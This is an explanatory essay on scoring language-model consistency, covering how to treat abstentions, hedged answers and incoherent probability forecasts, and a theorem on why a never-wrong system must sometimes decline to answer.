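Both models score 2/6 under this rule. Under either of the other two, the first model still scores 2/6, but the second scores a perfect 1.

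Joint abstentions can also account for much of the agreement. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 122 questions about the order of historical events in three prompt formats. The model abstained on 3.3% of the questions when asked for brief reasoning and a tagged answer, 25.4% when asked for a tagged answer alone, and 45.9% when asked for an answer in plain text. Its final answers agreed on 32.0% of the questions between the first and second formats, but on 58.2% between the second and third. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the model abstaining more often in both of those formats.

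The published percentages are enough to set limits on this effect. At most 25.4% of the questions can have received an abstention in both the second and third formats, since that is the total for the second. At least 14.8% must have, because otherwise too few questions would have two committed answers to produce 58.2% agreement. So between a quarter and 44% of the agreements were joint abstentions. The same arithmetic shows that at least 22.1% of the questions switched between the first two formats, which is about a third of all the disagreements there. (Yu and colleagues changed the format and not the question, and they had to extract the plain-text answers by a rougher method, so some of the disagreement may be noise.)

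In an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) applied a version of this rule to opinions. They assembled more than 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese on over 300 topics, such as euthanasia and Thanksgiving. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. In the main experiments, the model had to support or oppose something. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent, and on American topics in English they were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Moore and colleagues note that their method makes people look less consistent, because people could only answer yes or no, while the researchers recorded each model's probabilities for the options.

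Working with probabilities has an advantage for switches. If a model's probability of choosing "I don't know" rises from 48% to 52%, its most likely reply changes but its probabilities hardly do, and the measure registers only a small difference. Moore and colleagues take the probabilities for each wording and find the central distribution that lies closest to all of them on average. Inconsistency is the average distance from that centre. The distance comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and C are:

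D(P, C) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(C, M)

Here M is the average of P and C, and KL(P, M) is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ m) over the possible answers, where p and m are the probabilities of an answer under P and M.

Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 1 under half the wordings of a question about euthanasia, and gives "oppose" a probability of 1 under the other half. The centre is then 50–50, and the midpoint between the centre and either answer is 75–25. The divergence between either answer and the centre is ¾ × ln(4/3), or 0.216. Moore and colleagues give the maximum for two answers as about 0.46, which is the square root of 0.216, although their printed formula has no square root. With a third answer, "neutral", the maximum rises to about 0.56.

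Moore and colleagues also let the models choose an option such as "I don't know", which they labelled neutral. This option raises the maximum possible inconsistency from 0.46 to 0.56. As a percentage of the maximum, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Yi, a Chinese model, which did not improve on paraphrases. The raw values did not change significantly. An unchanged raw value of 0.10 is 22% of 0.46 but only 18% of 0.56, so the larger denominator could produce a slight improvement by itself. Dividing by 0.56 also understates the inconsistency of a model that hardly ever chooses "neutral", because in practice its maximum is still close to 0.46. The study is therefore weak evidence that permission to abstain makes models more consistent.

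This measure also has the weakness of the rule behind it. When the model is certain of each answer, "supports" is as far from "neutral" as it is from "opposes", so the measure penalizes abstaining as much as changing sides.

### Counting only contradictions

The third rule is based on logic. An assignment is a complete set of answers, one for each question. The relations between the questions permit only some assignments. For four wordings of one question, the permitted assignments are those with the same answer throughout, such as A, A, A, A or B, B, B, B. A model that abstains leaves blanks, so its replies form a partial assignment. A partial assignment is consistent if some way of filling in the blanks produces a permitted assignment.

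The replies A, A, blank, blank pass this test because A, A, A, A completes them. The *Homeland* replies, A, A, blank, B, fail because no entry in the blank can reconcile A with B. Replacing an answer with a blank never makes a consistent set inconsistent, since whatever completed the set before still completes it. On this account, beliefs are commitments, so a model that always abstains is perfectly consistent because it has no commitments that could conflict.

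Strictly, the logical test gives a single yes or no for the whole set, and the *Homeland* replies fail it. The score of 4/6 is a graded substitute calculated over all the pairs. If a model answers A once and B once and then abstains eight times, its only two answers contradict each other, yet it scores 1 − 1/45, or 98%. If the evaluator drops the abstentions, only the pair of committed answers remains, and the score is 0. The first and third rules count the same contradictions and differ only in the denominator.

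Checking answers in pairs can also miss inconsistencies when the questions are related but different. Suppose a model says that Anna is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl, and that Carl is older than Anna. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. If the model instead answers "don't know" when asked whether Carl is older than Anna, its replies are consistent, because it could still answer "no" without contradicting itself. But "no" is the only answer that fits, so the model has declined a question that its other answers settle. Rewordings are the simplest case of this. If the wordings are equivalent, a model that answers "Showtime" to one has settled all the others.

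### When a model answers one wording and denies knowing on another

The main objection to counting only contradictions is that this rule gives full marks to a model that names the right network under one wording and says "I don't know" under another. "I don't know" doesn't conflict with "Showtime", but it is a claim about what the model knows, and it is false if the model does know the answer.

Yu and colleagues found failures of this kind with questions that combine several facts. They first checked that a model could reliably supply each fact on its own, then asked the combined question. One version of Qwen2.5 could correctly say when penicillin was discovered and when the First World War ended, but replied "insufficient evidence" when asked which came first. The researchers examined 251 apparent failures and classed 27 as excessive abstention. They counted these as real failures of reasoning,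 along with cases in which the model put the dates in the wrong order.

The objection assumes that the answer the model did give shows knowledge. Faghih and colleagues defend that assumption for questions with free-form answers. They argue that a correct answer to just one of several paraphrases of a question is strong evidence that the model has the information, because it could have given so many different replies. They add that this doesn't show how reliably the model uses the information.

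The argument is weaker when there are few plausible answers. If a model guesses independently on five wordings of a yes-or-no question, it has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, chance of being right at least once. The *Homeland* question allows a free-form answer, but a model that knows only that the show was an American cable drama might choose among four networks. Five guesses would then have a 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%, chance of including the right one. If "Showtime" was such a guess, "I don't know" was the accurate reply. When a model switches between abstaining and answering, one of the two replies misrepresents what it knows, but the switch doesn't show which.

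Supporters of the rule can accept all this and still argue that a switch is a different fault and should be scored separately. The harms differ, since a contradiction means that at least one user received a false answer, while a switch may only mean that a user received no answer. The remedies may differ too. Adjusting when the model abstains might fix switches, but it would not help a model that confidently answers Showtime under one wording and HBO under another.

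The switch rate, S ÷ N, is the natural measure, and it should be reported with the model's coverage, the share of items on which it commits to an answer. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions in four wordings, and both have 75% coverage. One abstains on every wording of 25 questions and answers every wording of the rest, so its switch rate is zero. The other abstains on one wording of every question, so half its pairs are switches. Coverage alone would not show that the first model's abstentions depend on the question and the second's on the wording. For the *Homeland* replies, an evaluator would report that 2 of the 3 committed pairs are contradictions, 3 of the 6 pairs are switches, and coverage is 3/4.

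Reporting the four counts separately is better than choosing one rule, because readers can calculate the score under any of the three rules from the counts but can't recover the counts from a single score. Anyone who must rank models by one figure still has to decide how many switches are as bad as a contradiction, and that decision can't be made by logic alone.

### Abstention as a point on a scale

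Opinion surveys often ask for degrees of agreement, which allows other ways of handling abstention. An evaluator can place "strongly disagree" at −1, "neutral" at 0 and "strongly agree" at 1, and measure how far apart two replies are. Since the largest possible distance is 2, the score is

consistency = 1 − (average distance between replies ÷ 2)

The simplest way to include "don't know" is to place it at 0, on the theory that somebody without an opinion is neutral. If A means "strongly agree" and B means "strongly disagree", the replies A, A, "don't know", B then score 5/12, or 0.42. A switch between "don't know" and either answer lowers the score half as much as a switch between A and B. Placing "don't know" at 0 is reasonable for matters of taste, where having no preference is much the same as being neutral.

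Treating "don't know" as a midpoint is less reasonable for questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, because somebody who says that the arguments balance has taken a position, unlike somebody who has never considered them. The method makes no sense for factual questions, because there is no midpoint between answers such as Showtime and HBO.

Placing "don't know" anywhere else on the scale can be just as arbitrary. *Validation of the Equine Behaviour Assessment and Research Questionnaire (E-BARQ)*, a survey of horse owners, ranked "not observed" and "not applicable" one step below "never". An owner who has never seen how a horse behaves in a trailer therefore scores further from "always" than an owner who has watched it many times and seen no trouble.

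Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, score refusals on a separate axis from other answers. Their survey has 12 to 38 questions on each of 20 topics, such as immigration and surrogacy, and every question includes the option "Refused". They asked ten models each question five times in the same words, so their score measures stability under repetition, which they call reliability. They score ordinary answers as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a refusal as 0.5i, where i is the imaginary unit. This places a refusal half a unit from the neutral point, on an axis at right angles to the scale.

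By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from a refusal to an answer at position p is √(p² + 0.25).

| Reply paired with a refusal | Position | Distance | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree or strongly disagree | ±1 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| Agree or disagree | ±0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Another refusal | 0.5i | 0 | 1 |

The method keeps refusal distinct from neutrality and places it equally far from agreement and disagreement of equal strength. If a model strongly agrees three times and refuses twice, its reliability is 0.66. Its reliability would be 0.40 if it strongly disagreed those two times instead, and 1 if the evaluator dropped the refusals.

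But the distances also produce an odd ranking. A model that answers "agree" and then "disagree" has contradicted itself, yet the pair scores 0.50, higher than the 0.44 for answering "strongly agree" and then refusing, which is not a contradiction. The distance to a refusal grows with the strength of the other answer. No point can be equally far from all five answers, since they lie on a straight line, so an evaluator who wants the same penalty for every switch between an answer and a refusal has to set it directly. The height of 0.5 is also a choice. At a height of 0, a refusal would be identical to a neutral answer, and raising the height increases the penalty for every such switch. Kour and colleagues say they wanted refusals to stay close to neutral, but the data don't determine how close.

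They don't use this placement throughout the paper. Their index of how strongly a model takes sides and their measure of how far two models differ both count refusals as neutral answers. They leave refusals out when they report how often a model substantially changes its opinion after reflection. Each choice may suit its purpose, but the figures are harder to compare because the same replies are treated in three different ways.

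### Refusals and ignorance

To apply any of these rules, a scorer needs to know what kind of abstention the model gave. A model that gives a mayor's home address under one wording and declines under another for privacy reasons has applied its policy unevenly, but its refusal is not a "don't know" answer.

Suppose that under a third wording the model says it doesn't know the address. If the evaluator counts abstention as one more answer and uses one label for all abstentions, the second and third replies agree, and the model scores 1/3. With separate labels for refusal and ignorance, no two replies agree, and it scores 0. If only contradictions count against the model, it scores 1 with either labelling. Readers can't tell from any of these scores that the model has one fault in its policy and another in its account of what it knows, so the evaluator needs to report a separate rate for each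 kind of switch.

Labels can mix refusals with a lack of knowledge even when a survey has a separate option for refusals. In the study by Kour and colleagues, the prompt that asks for reasoning includes an example refusal, which selects "No opinion" and cites a lack of information as the reason. A model that follows the example will choose "Refused" when it is uninformed, so the results probably count some uninformed replies as refusals.

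If a score is meant to describe beliefs, the case for dropping refusals is stronger than the case for dropping "don't know", because a refusal may well conceal a definite answer, much as the deleted ratings in de Raadt's simulations did. But refusals cluster on sensitive topics, and the few answers that remain can distort the score. Kour and colleagues report that only 9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies about abortion were valid answers with a position on the scale. Since the model produced no malformed replies, the other 91% were presumably refusals. The average position in that 9% was −1.00, the strongest possible support for abortion rights. Counting the refusals as neutral would bring the average to about −0.09. The first average makes the model look like a committed partisan and the second makes it look indifferent, although it mostly declined to answer.

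Unusable output is closer to a missing reply than to an abstention. The horse survey made a similar distinction, keeping "not observed" as a response but treating a skipped question as missing. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, to cases that can belong to more than one category. For each case, it counts only the raters who had the opportunity to judge it. In a consistency test, the evaluator would exclude a wording if a technical fault cut off the reply or, better, run it again. The evaluator would keep a wording that got the reply "I don't know", because the model had the opportunity to answer.

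## How should hedged answers be compared?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model in three different wordings whether Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and the model replies "yes", "probably yes" and "I'm not sure". "Yes" and "probably yes" favour the same answer, but a reader would rely more on the first, so they don't fully agree. "Probably yes" and "I'm not sure" don't contradict each other, since somebody with a weak leaning could honestly give both.

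### Three treatments

The simplest method converts each hedged answer to a yes or a no, so "probably yes" counts as "yes". This is enough if the evaluator only wants to know which answer the model favours, but it ignores how strongly the model favours it. As with a threshold for abstaining, a change in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a contradiction, but a change from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't count as any inconsistency. "I'm not sure" favours neither answer, so the evaluator has to make the model guess or apply a rule for abstentions.

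A second treatment maps each reply to a probability, such as 0.95 for "yes", 0.7 for "probably yes" and 0.5 for "I'm not sure". The score then reflects differences in strength, but the evaluator has attributed an exact figure to the model that it never stated. The 0.5 is especially doubtful, for the same reason that it is doubtful to place "don't know" at the midpoint of an opinion scale.

For open questions, the probability applies to the answer the model names. "Probably Showtime" and "probably HBO", at 0.7 each, add up to 1.4, which is impossible if only one network can have aired *Homeland* first. But "possibly Showtime" and "possibly HBO", at 0.4 each, add up to 0.8, so they are compatible, although they would count as a contradiction under the first treatment.

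The third treatment maps each reply to a range, for example:

- "yes": 0.85 to 1
- "probably yes": 0.55 to 0.9
- "I'm not sure": 0.3 to 0.7
- "probably no": 0.1 to 0.45
- "no": 0 to 0.15

Two replies to equivalent wordings are compatible if their ranges overlap, because a single probability could then fit both. If one question negates the other, the evaluator first subtracts both limits of one range from 1, so that 0.55 to 0.9 becomes 0.1 to 0.45. With more than two wordings, a single probability fits all the replies if and only if the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit.

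Ranges avoid false precision, but they favour vague replies, because a hedge that covers 0 to 1 can never clash with another answer. A near miss and a flat contradiction also count the same. Narrow ranges, by contrast, exaggerate small differences. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models to hedge, assigns one phrase to each band of confidence, with "impossible" for 0 to 0.1. That works for training, but in a consistency test a move from 0.09 to 0.11 would change the band and look like a clash.

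### How likely is "likely"?

The second and third treatments both need a table for converting words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people take "possible" to mean close to 0 and others close to 50, so the human average is misleading.

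A table of human averages can make sensible answers look incoherent. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 0.85, so if a model calls a claim likely and its negation unlikely, the two probabilities fall short of 1 by 0.15. With the models' own averages for the two words, the sum differs from 1 by only about 0.04.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. On average, the second number was within 4.5 points of the original for GPT-5.5 and within 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 3 8B was off by 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. For such a model, much of the apparent inconsistency between hedged answers could come from converting between words and numbers.

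A model may also use a word differently from how it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a number to each phrase according to how often answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.36, against 0.85 for people, and the value for "likely" was 0. The zero is hard to take literally and may rest on few examples. These values measure how reliable the answers were, which isn't necessarily the confidence the model was expressing.

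In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model uses its own hedges consistently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how rarely its repeated answers contradicted that sentence, then averaged these estimates for each hedge. For GPT-5, the averages from one set of questions predicted confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other kinds of task. So even a table of hedges and confidence levels made for one model may fail on a different kind of task.

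A judge model may also interpret hedges inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing a hedge as a distribution of readings, because people interpret hedges so differently. An evaluator can avoid converting hedges to probabilities by asking the model for a number, as most research on forecasting does.

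### When are probabilities coherent?

Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. Let F(P) be the probability that a model gives to claim P. The table lists some conditions that coherence imposes.

| Relation between the questions | Condition |
|---|---|
| Q is a paraphrase of P | F(P) = F(Q) |
| One question is the negation of the other | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
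| P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| Questions about P, Q, either and both | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| Q given P | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |

For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second event can't be less probable than the first.

Real forecasts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so an evaluator needs to measure how far they deviate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on arbitrage, or trading on inconsistent prices for a guaranteed profit. The measure works as follows for a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b.

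1. Treat a and b as prices that a trader may change. Moving a price from p₀ to p₁ earns the trader ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. A negative result is a loss.
2. The trader looks for a profit that is certain whatever happens. Since exactly one of the two statements is true, the trader moves the claim to some price p and the negation to 1 − p.
3. If the claim is true, the two trades together earn ln(p² ÷ (a(1 − b))). If it is false, they earn ln((1 − p)² ÷ ((1 − a)b)).
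4. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal.

Solving for that point gives the violation score:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b sum to 1, the score V is 0. For the pair (0.5, 0.6), the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which sum to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. For (0.89, 0.01), the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, which sum to 0.972, so V is about 0.057.

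Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, yet the second scores nearly six times as high because the score depends on ratios. The second pair puts the chance that the claim is false at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other, an elevenfold difference, while the first pair puts it at 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead measures the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which equals the largest change to any one forecast needed to make the whole set coherent. On this measure, both pairs score 0.05. The logarithmic score is better suited to rare dangers, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot.

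The formula also works for two wordings of the same question, if b is 1 minus the probability given to the second wording. The next table applies the three treatments to pairs of replies, using the example probabilities and ranges above.

| Replies to two wordings | Forced to yes or no | Violation score | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably yes", "I'm not sure" | No verdict | 0.04 | Compatible |
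| "Yes", "probably yes" | Agree | 0.13 | Compatible |
| "Probably yes", "probably no" | Contradict | 0.17 | Incompatible |
| "Yes", "I'm not sure" | No verdict | 0.33 | Incompatible |
| "Yes", "no" | Contradict | 1.66 | Incompatible |

The violation score distinguishes hedged disagreement from flat contradiction, but it penalizes the pair "yes" and "I'm not sure" about twice as heavily as "probably yes" and "probably no". An evaluator who cares most about whether answers switch between yes and no would want the second pair penalized more. The score in the last row also depends heavily on the number chosen for "yes". It is 1.66 when "yes" is 0.95, but infinite when "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0.

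### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether coherence could indicate forecasting skill before anyone knew the outcomes. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, and had GPT-4o write logically related versions. They tested forecasters built on eight models, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions covering ten kinds of check. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

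Less coherent forecasters were generally less accurate. Across all checks, the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlation was highest for the check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, the most familiar check, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation may only reflect that better models do better at both tasks. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

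More recently, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events involving a stock's price the next day, one event at a time. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Even the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave probabilities that someone could bet against for a guaranteed profit. Chance explains little of this incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. When the model saw all 14 questions together, the incoherence almost disappeared. That may be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on coherence across the outcomes of a single event when they gave those probabilities together. A consistency test that uses separate conversations is harder for models, but it is closer to what different users experience.

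Making forecasts coherent doesn't by itself make them accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news but still broke the negation rule. An untrained model that reconciled the forecasts removed all the measured incoherence but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained for the task, which also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82% to 90% of the incoherence and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

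### Replies that survey opinions

A model asked whether euthanasia should be legal may reply that supporters stress autonomy and opponents fear pressure on vulnerable patients. Scoring this reply as 0.5 would be a mistake, because the model has described a debate without saying how strong either side's case is. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a single confidence figure can't show whether a model lacks knowledge, finds the prompt ambiguous or is unsure what behaviour its developers want. A reply that surveys opinions may reflect any of these, or a deliberate policy of neutrality.

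A hedged reply still contains claims that an evaluator can compare. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) splits each response into assertions and scores how decisively the model makes each one. When a reply only surveys opinions on whether euthanasia should be legal, the evaluator can record an abstention on that question and compare the claims about the debate separately. If one reply says that most doctors support legalization and another says that most oppose it, the model has contradicted itself about doctors, although it has taken no side on euthanasia.

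### Does the hedge match the model's behaviour?

A hedge can also be read as a forecast of the model's own behaviour. On the definition that Yona and colleagues use, a model expresses uncertainty faithfully if "I am confident" means that it would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. Liu and colleagues turn this into a score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

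A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence across its assertions. A judge model rates each assertion's decisiveness from 0 to 1, and internal confidence is the agreement between the assertion and 20 further answers to the same question. If 14 of the 20 answers are Showtime and six are HBO, the response "probably Showtime", with a decisiveness of 0.7, has a faithfulness of 1, while "definitely Showtime", with a decisiveness of 1, has a faithfulness of 0.7.

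A model can contradict itself even when its hedges accurately reflect its uncertainty. If it names Showtime 70% of the time and HBO 30% of the time, its answers will differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). These answers are still unstable, but the user can see from the hedges that they are uncertain, so the evaluator should report clashes between hedged answers separately from clashes between flat assertions.

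Abstentions affect this measure too. Suppose the model says Showtime in ten of the 20 further answers and declines to answer in the other ten. Liu and colleagues count an answer that neither supports nor opposes the assertion as half a disagreement, which gives a confidence of 0.75. Liu and Cohan count only contradictions, which gives a confidence of 1.

Liu and colleagues found that the 16 models they tested largely failed to match their wording to their confidence, although prompting them to reflect on their certainty helped. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training a model to reason at length does not in itself improve the match. They also estimated internal confidence in three ways, and the estimates often disagreed. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a set of expert questions, average confidence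 was 0.82 when estimated from the model's internal activations, 0.61 from the probabilities of its words, and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Whether a hedge counts as unfaithful therefore depends partly on how confidence is estimated.

Giving the same confidence to every paraphrase is not enough for consistency either. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave steady values when the prompt changed, but they barely distinguished answers with different meanings. If a model is 70% confident in Showtime under one wording and 70% confident in HBO under another, its answers are incoherent even though its confidence is the same.

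## Must a consistent system that is never wrong sometimes decline to answer?

A model that answers every wording of a problem correctly can pass a consistency test without ever abstaining. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove that for some simple arithmetic problems no computer program can answer every wording correctly, however much time and memory it has. They call this the Consistent Reasoning Paradox because a program can always be right on the same problems if each comes in only one wording. They propose letting the program say "I don't know".

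### What the terms mean

Bastounis and colleagues use "sentence" for any text that states a problem, and they define the other terms as follows.

- Equivalent sentences describe the same problem.
- A system that always answers gives a definite answer to every sentence. It never says "I don't know" and never runs forever.
- A system reasons consistently if, whenever it is right on one sentence, it is right on every equivalent sentence. If it may say "I don't know", it must be right or say "I don't know" on each of the others.
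- A trustworthy system is never wrong when it answers.
- The "I don't know" function of a trustworthy system has the value 0 for sentences on which the system always declines, and 1 for all others.

Consistent reasoning in this sense depends on whether a model's answers are correct, not whether they agree. A model that answers Showtime to one wording of the *Homeland* question and "I don't know" to another reasons consistently, even though its response changed. A model that answers HBO to one wording and Fox to another has contradicted itself, but it breaks the definition only if it gives the right answer, Showtime, to a third.

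### The treatment-time problem

A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose non-negative durations x₁ and x₂ that minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1. The whole dose should come from the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the second treatment alone takes 2 seconds and the first alone would take 10. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to 2 seconds is optimal.

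In the version used for the proof, at least one rate is 1/2 and neither exceeds 1/2. The right answer is therefore (2, 0), (0, 2) or, when the rates are equal, any split between those two. The proof allows an error of a quarter of the treatment time.

This is easy when rates are written as ordinary fractions. It becomes difficult when a sentence instead describes each rate by a computer program, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 definition of a computable number. The program takes a whole number n and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate. One program for 1/2 always returns 1/2, and another returns 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. Both describe the same number, so swapping one for the other gives an equivalent sentence.

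A system can compare two such rates by running both programs for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each result can be off by up to 2⁻ⁿ, so once the results differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, the larger result must belong to the larger rate. This happens by n = 4 for rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and by n = 12 for 0.5 and 0.499. If the rates are equal, the results never differ by that much, and the comparison runs forever. Until the comparison stops, the system cannot determine from the results whether the rates are equal or just very close.

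### One sentence per problem, or all of them

The first result is that if somebody picks one sentence for each problem, there is a system that is right on all the chosen sentences and never wrong on any other. The reason is simple. The collection contains infinitely many problems, but in only one of them are the rates equal. The system can store the one sentence chosen for that problem, together with a correct answer such as (2, 0), and run the comparison on everything else. If it meets a different description of the equal-rates problem, it runs forever. (The theorem shows only that this system exists. To build it, somebody would have to know which sentence to store.)

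The second result is that a system that always answers will be wrong on infinitely many sentences if it accepts every description of these problems. The proof takes the system's own code and builds a sentence to defeat it. The two programs in that sentence work like this:

1. When asked for precision n, they simulate the system on this very sentence for n steps.
2. If the system has not answered by then, both programs return 1/2.
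3. If the system chose the second treatment at step t ≤ n, the first program returns 1/2 and the second returns 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ. Only the first treatment is now right.
4. If the system gave any other answer at step t, the two programs exchange roles, and only the second treatment is right.

The system is wrong either way. The earlier results of 1/2 were legitimate, because 4⁻ᵗ is smaller than the permitted error at every earlier n. A system could avoid being wrong only by never answering, in which case the rates are equal. Inspecting the programs' code instead of running them does not help, since the argument applies to any method the system uses.

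A chatbot that answers every question about whether programs halt must sometimes be wrong, because no program can solve that problem. This was already known, and Bastounis and colleagues stress that their result is different, because a correct system does exist for their problems when each is worded in only one way. A system also does not need to recognise which sentences are equivalent, which is a harder task. For example, if a question asks for zero times a₁, the answer is 0 whatever number the program for a₁ describes.

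### Checking and explaining the answers

The third result is that no separate checking program that always reaches a verdict can judge every answer correctly, even if it is given a right answer for comparison. Suppose the system answers (0, 2) and the checker is given (2, 0) as a right answer. The system is wrong if the first rate is higher but right if the rates are equal, and the checker can't always determine which is true.

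Making random choices does not help the checker. If a randomised checker were right with a probability above 1/2 on every sentence, an ordinary program could work through the possible coin flips and adopt the majority verdict, which would make it a reliable checker. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem only rules out a checker that has a better than 1/2 chance of being right on every sentence. A checker could still be right about nearly all the sentences that people ask about.

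The fourth result is that a correct answer may have no proof. For a certain choice of one sentence per problem, a system exists that is always right, but the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that its answer to the equal-rates sentence is correct. (This assumes that the axioms never prove that a program halts when it doesn't.)

### Permission to give up

The fifth result restores trustworthiness by giving the system a budget. The system runs the comparison up to a chosen n, answers if the gap is large enough, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It is never wrong, and it can prove each answer it gives. A larger budget turns some abstentions into answers. If the rates are equal, the system declines at every budget, even though this is the only case in which either treatment would have been right.

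No system can work without the budget and decline only when the rates are equal. If one could, replacing each "I don't know" with (2, 0), which is correct for equal rates, would produce a system that always answers and is never wrong, and the second result rules that out. So any trustworthy system that stops after a fixed effort must also decline some sentences that have a single right answer. Increasing the budget can change an "I don't know" to an answer but cannot change an answer back to "I don't know", and for some sentences no amount of failed effort proves that more effort would never produce an answer.

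Such a system can also switch between answering and saying "I don't know" on equivalent sentences. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of n = 3, it answers only if the gap between the values the programs return exceeds 0.25. If they return exactly 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and the system answers. If they return 0.375 and 0.225, both within the permitted error of 0.125, the gap is 0.15 and it says "I don't know". The system has switched without making an error, which is the theorem's most direct support for recording switches separately from contradictions.

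A related theorem shows that a system may have to decline even a question that people find easy. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system that judges whether programs always finish, may abstain, and is never wrong. In the simplest version of the argument, a program queries the system about whether that same program finishes, then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops otherwise. An answer of "finishes" would therefore be wrong. Anyone who trusts the system never to be wrong can conclude that the program stops, even though the system cannot give that answer.

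### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that it applies to any human-level AI, because such a system must handle basic arithmetic and cannot limit the length of the questions it accepts. A person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of any length, so a machine that matches people must do so too. They also report that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced each solved one version of the treatment problem and got another wrong, and that Claude did much the same. A few examples can't show whether these errors were unavoidable or ordinary mistakes.

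The errors that the proof guarantees may also be harmless. If the system answers at step 10, the two rates differ by 4⁻¹⁰, or about one millionth, so choosing the slower treatment adds about four millionths of a second to a two-second treatment. The loss is even smaller if the system takes more steps. The proof classes this as a serious error because it defines error by the distance from the correct durations, not by the time lost.

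Most published criticism addresses an earlier theorem. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that language models cannot learn every computable function, and infer that the models will always hallucinate if used as general problem solvers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so enough data could in theory cover them all. He adds that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, which fits the remedy Bastounis and colleagues propose.

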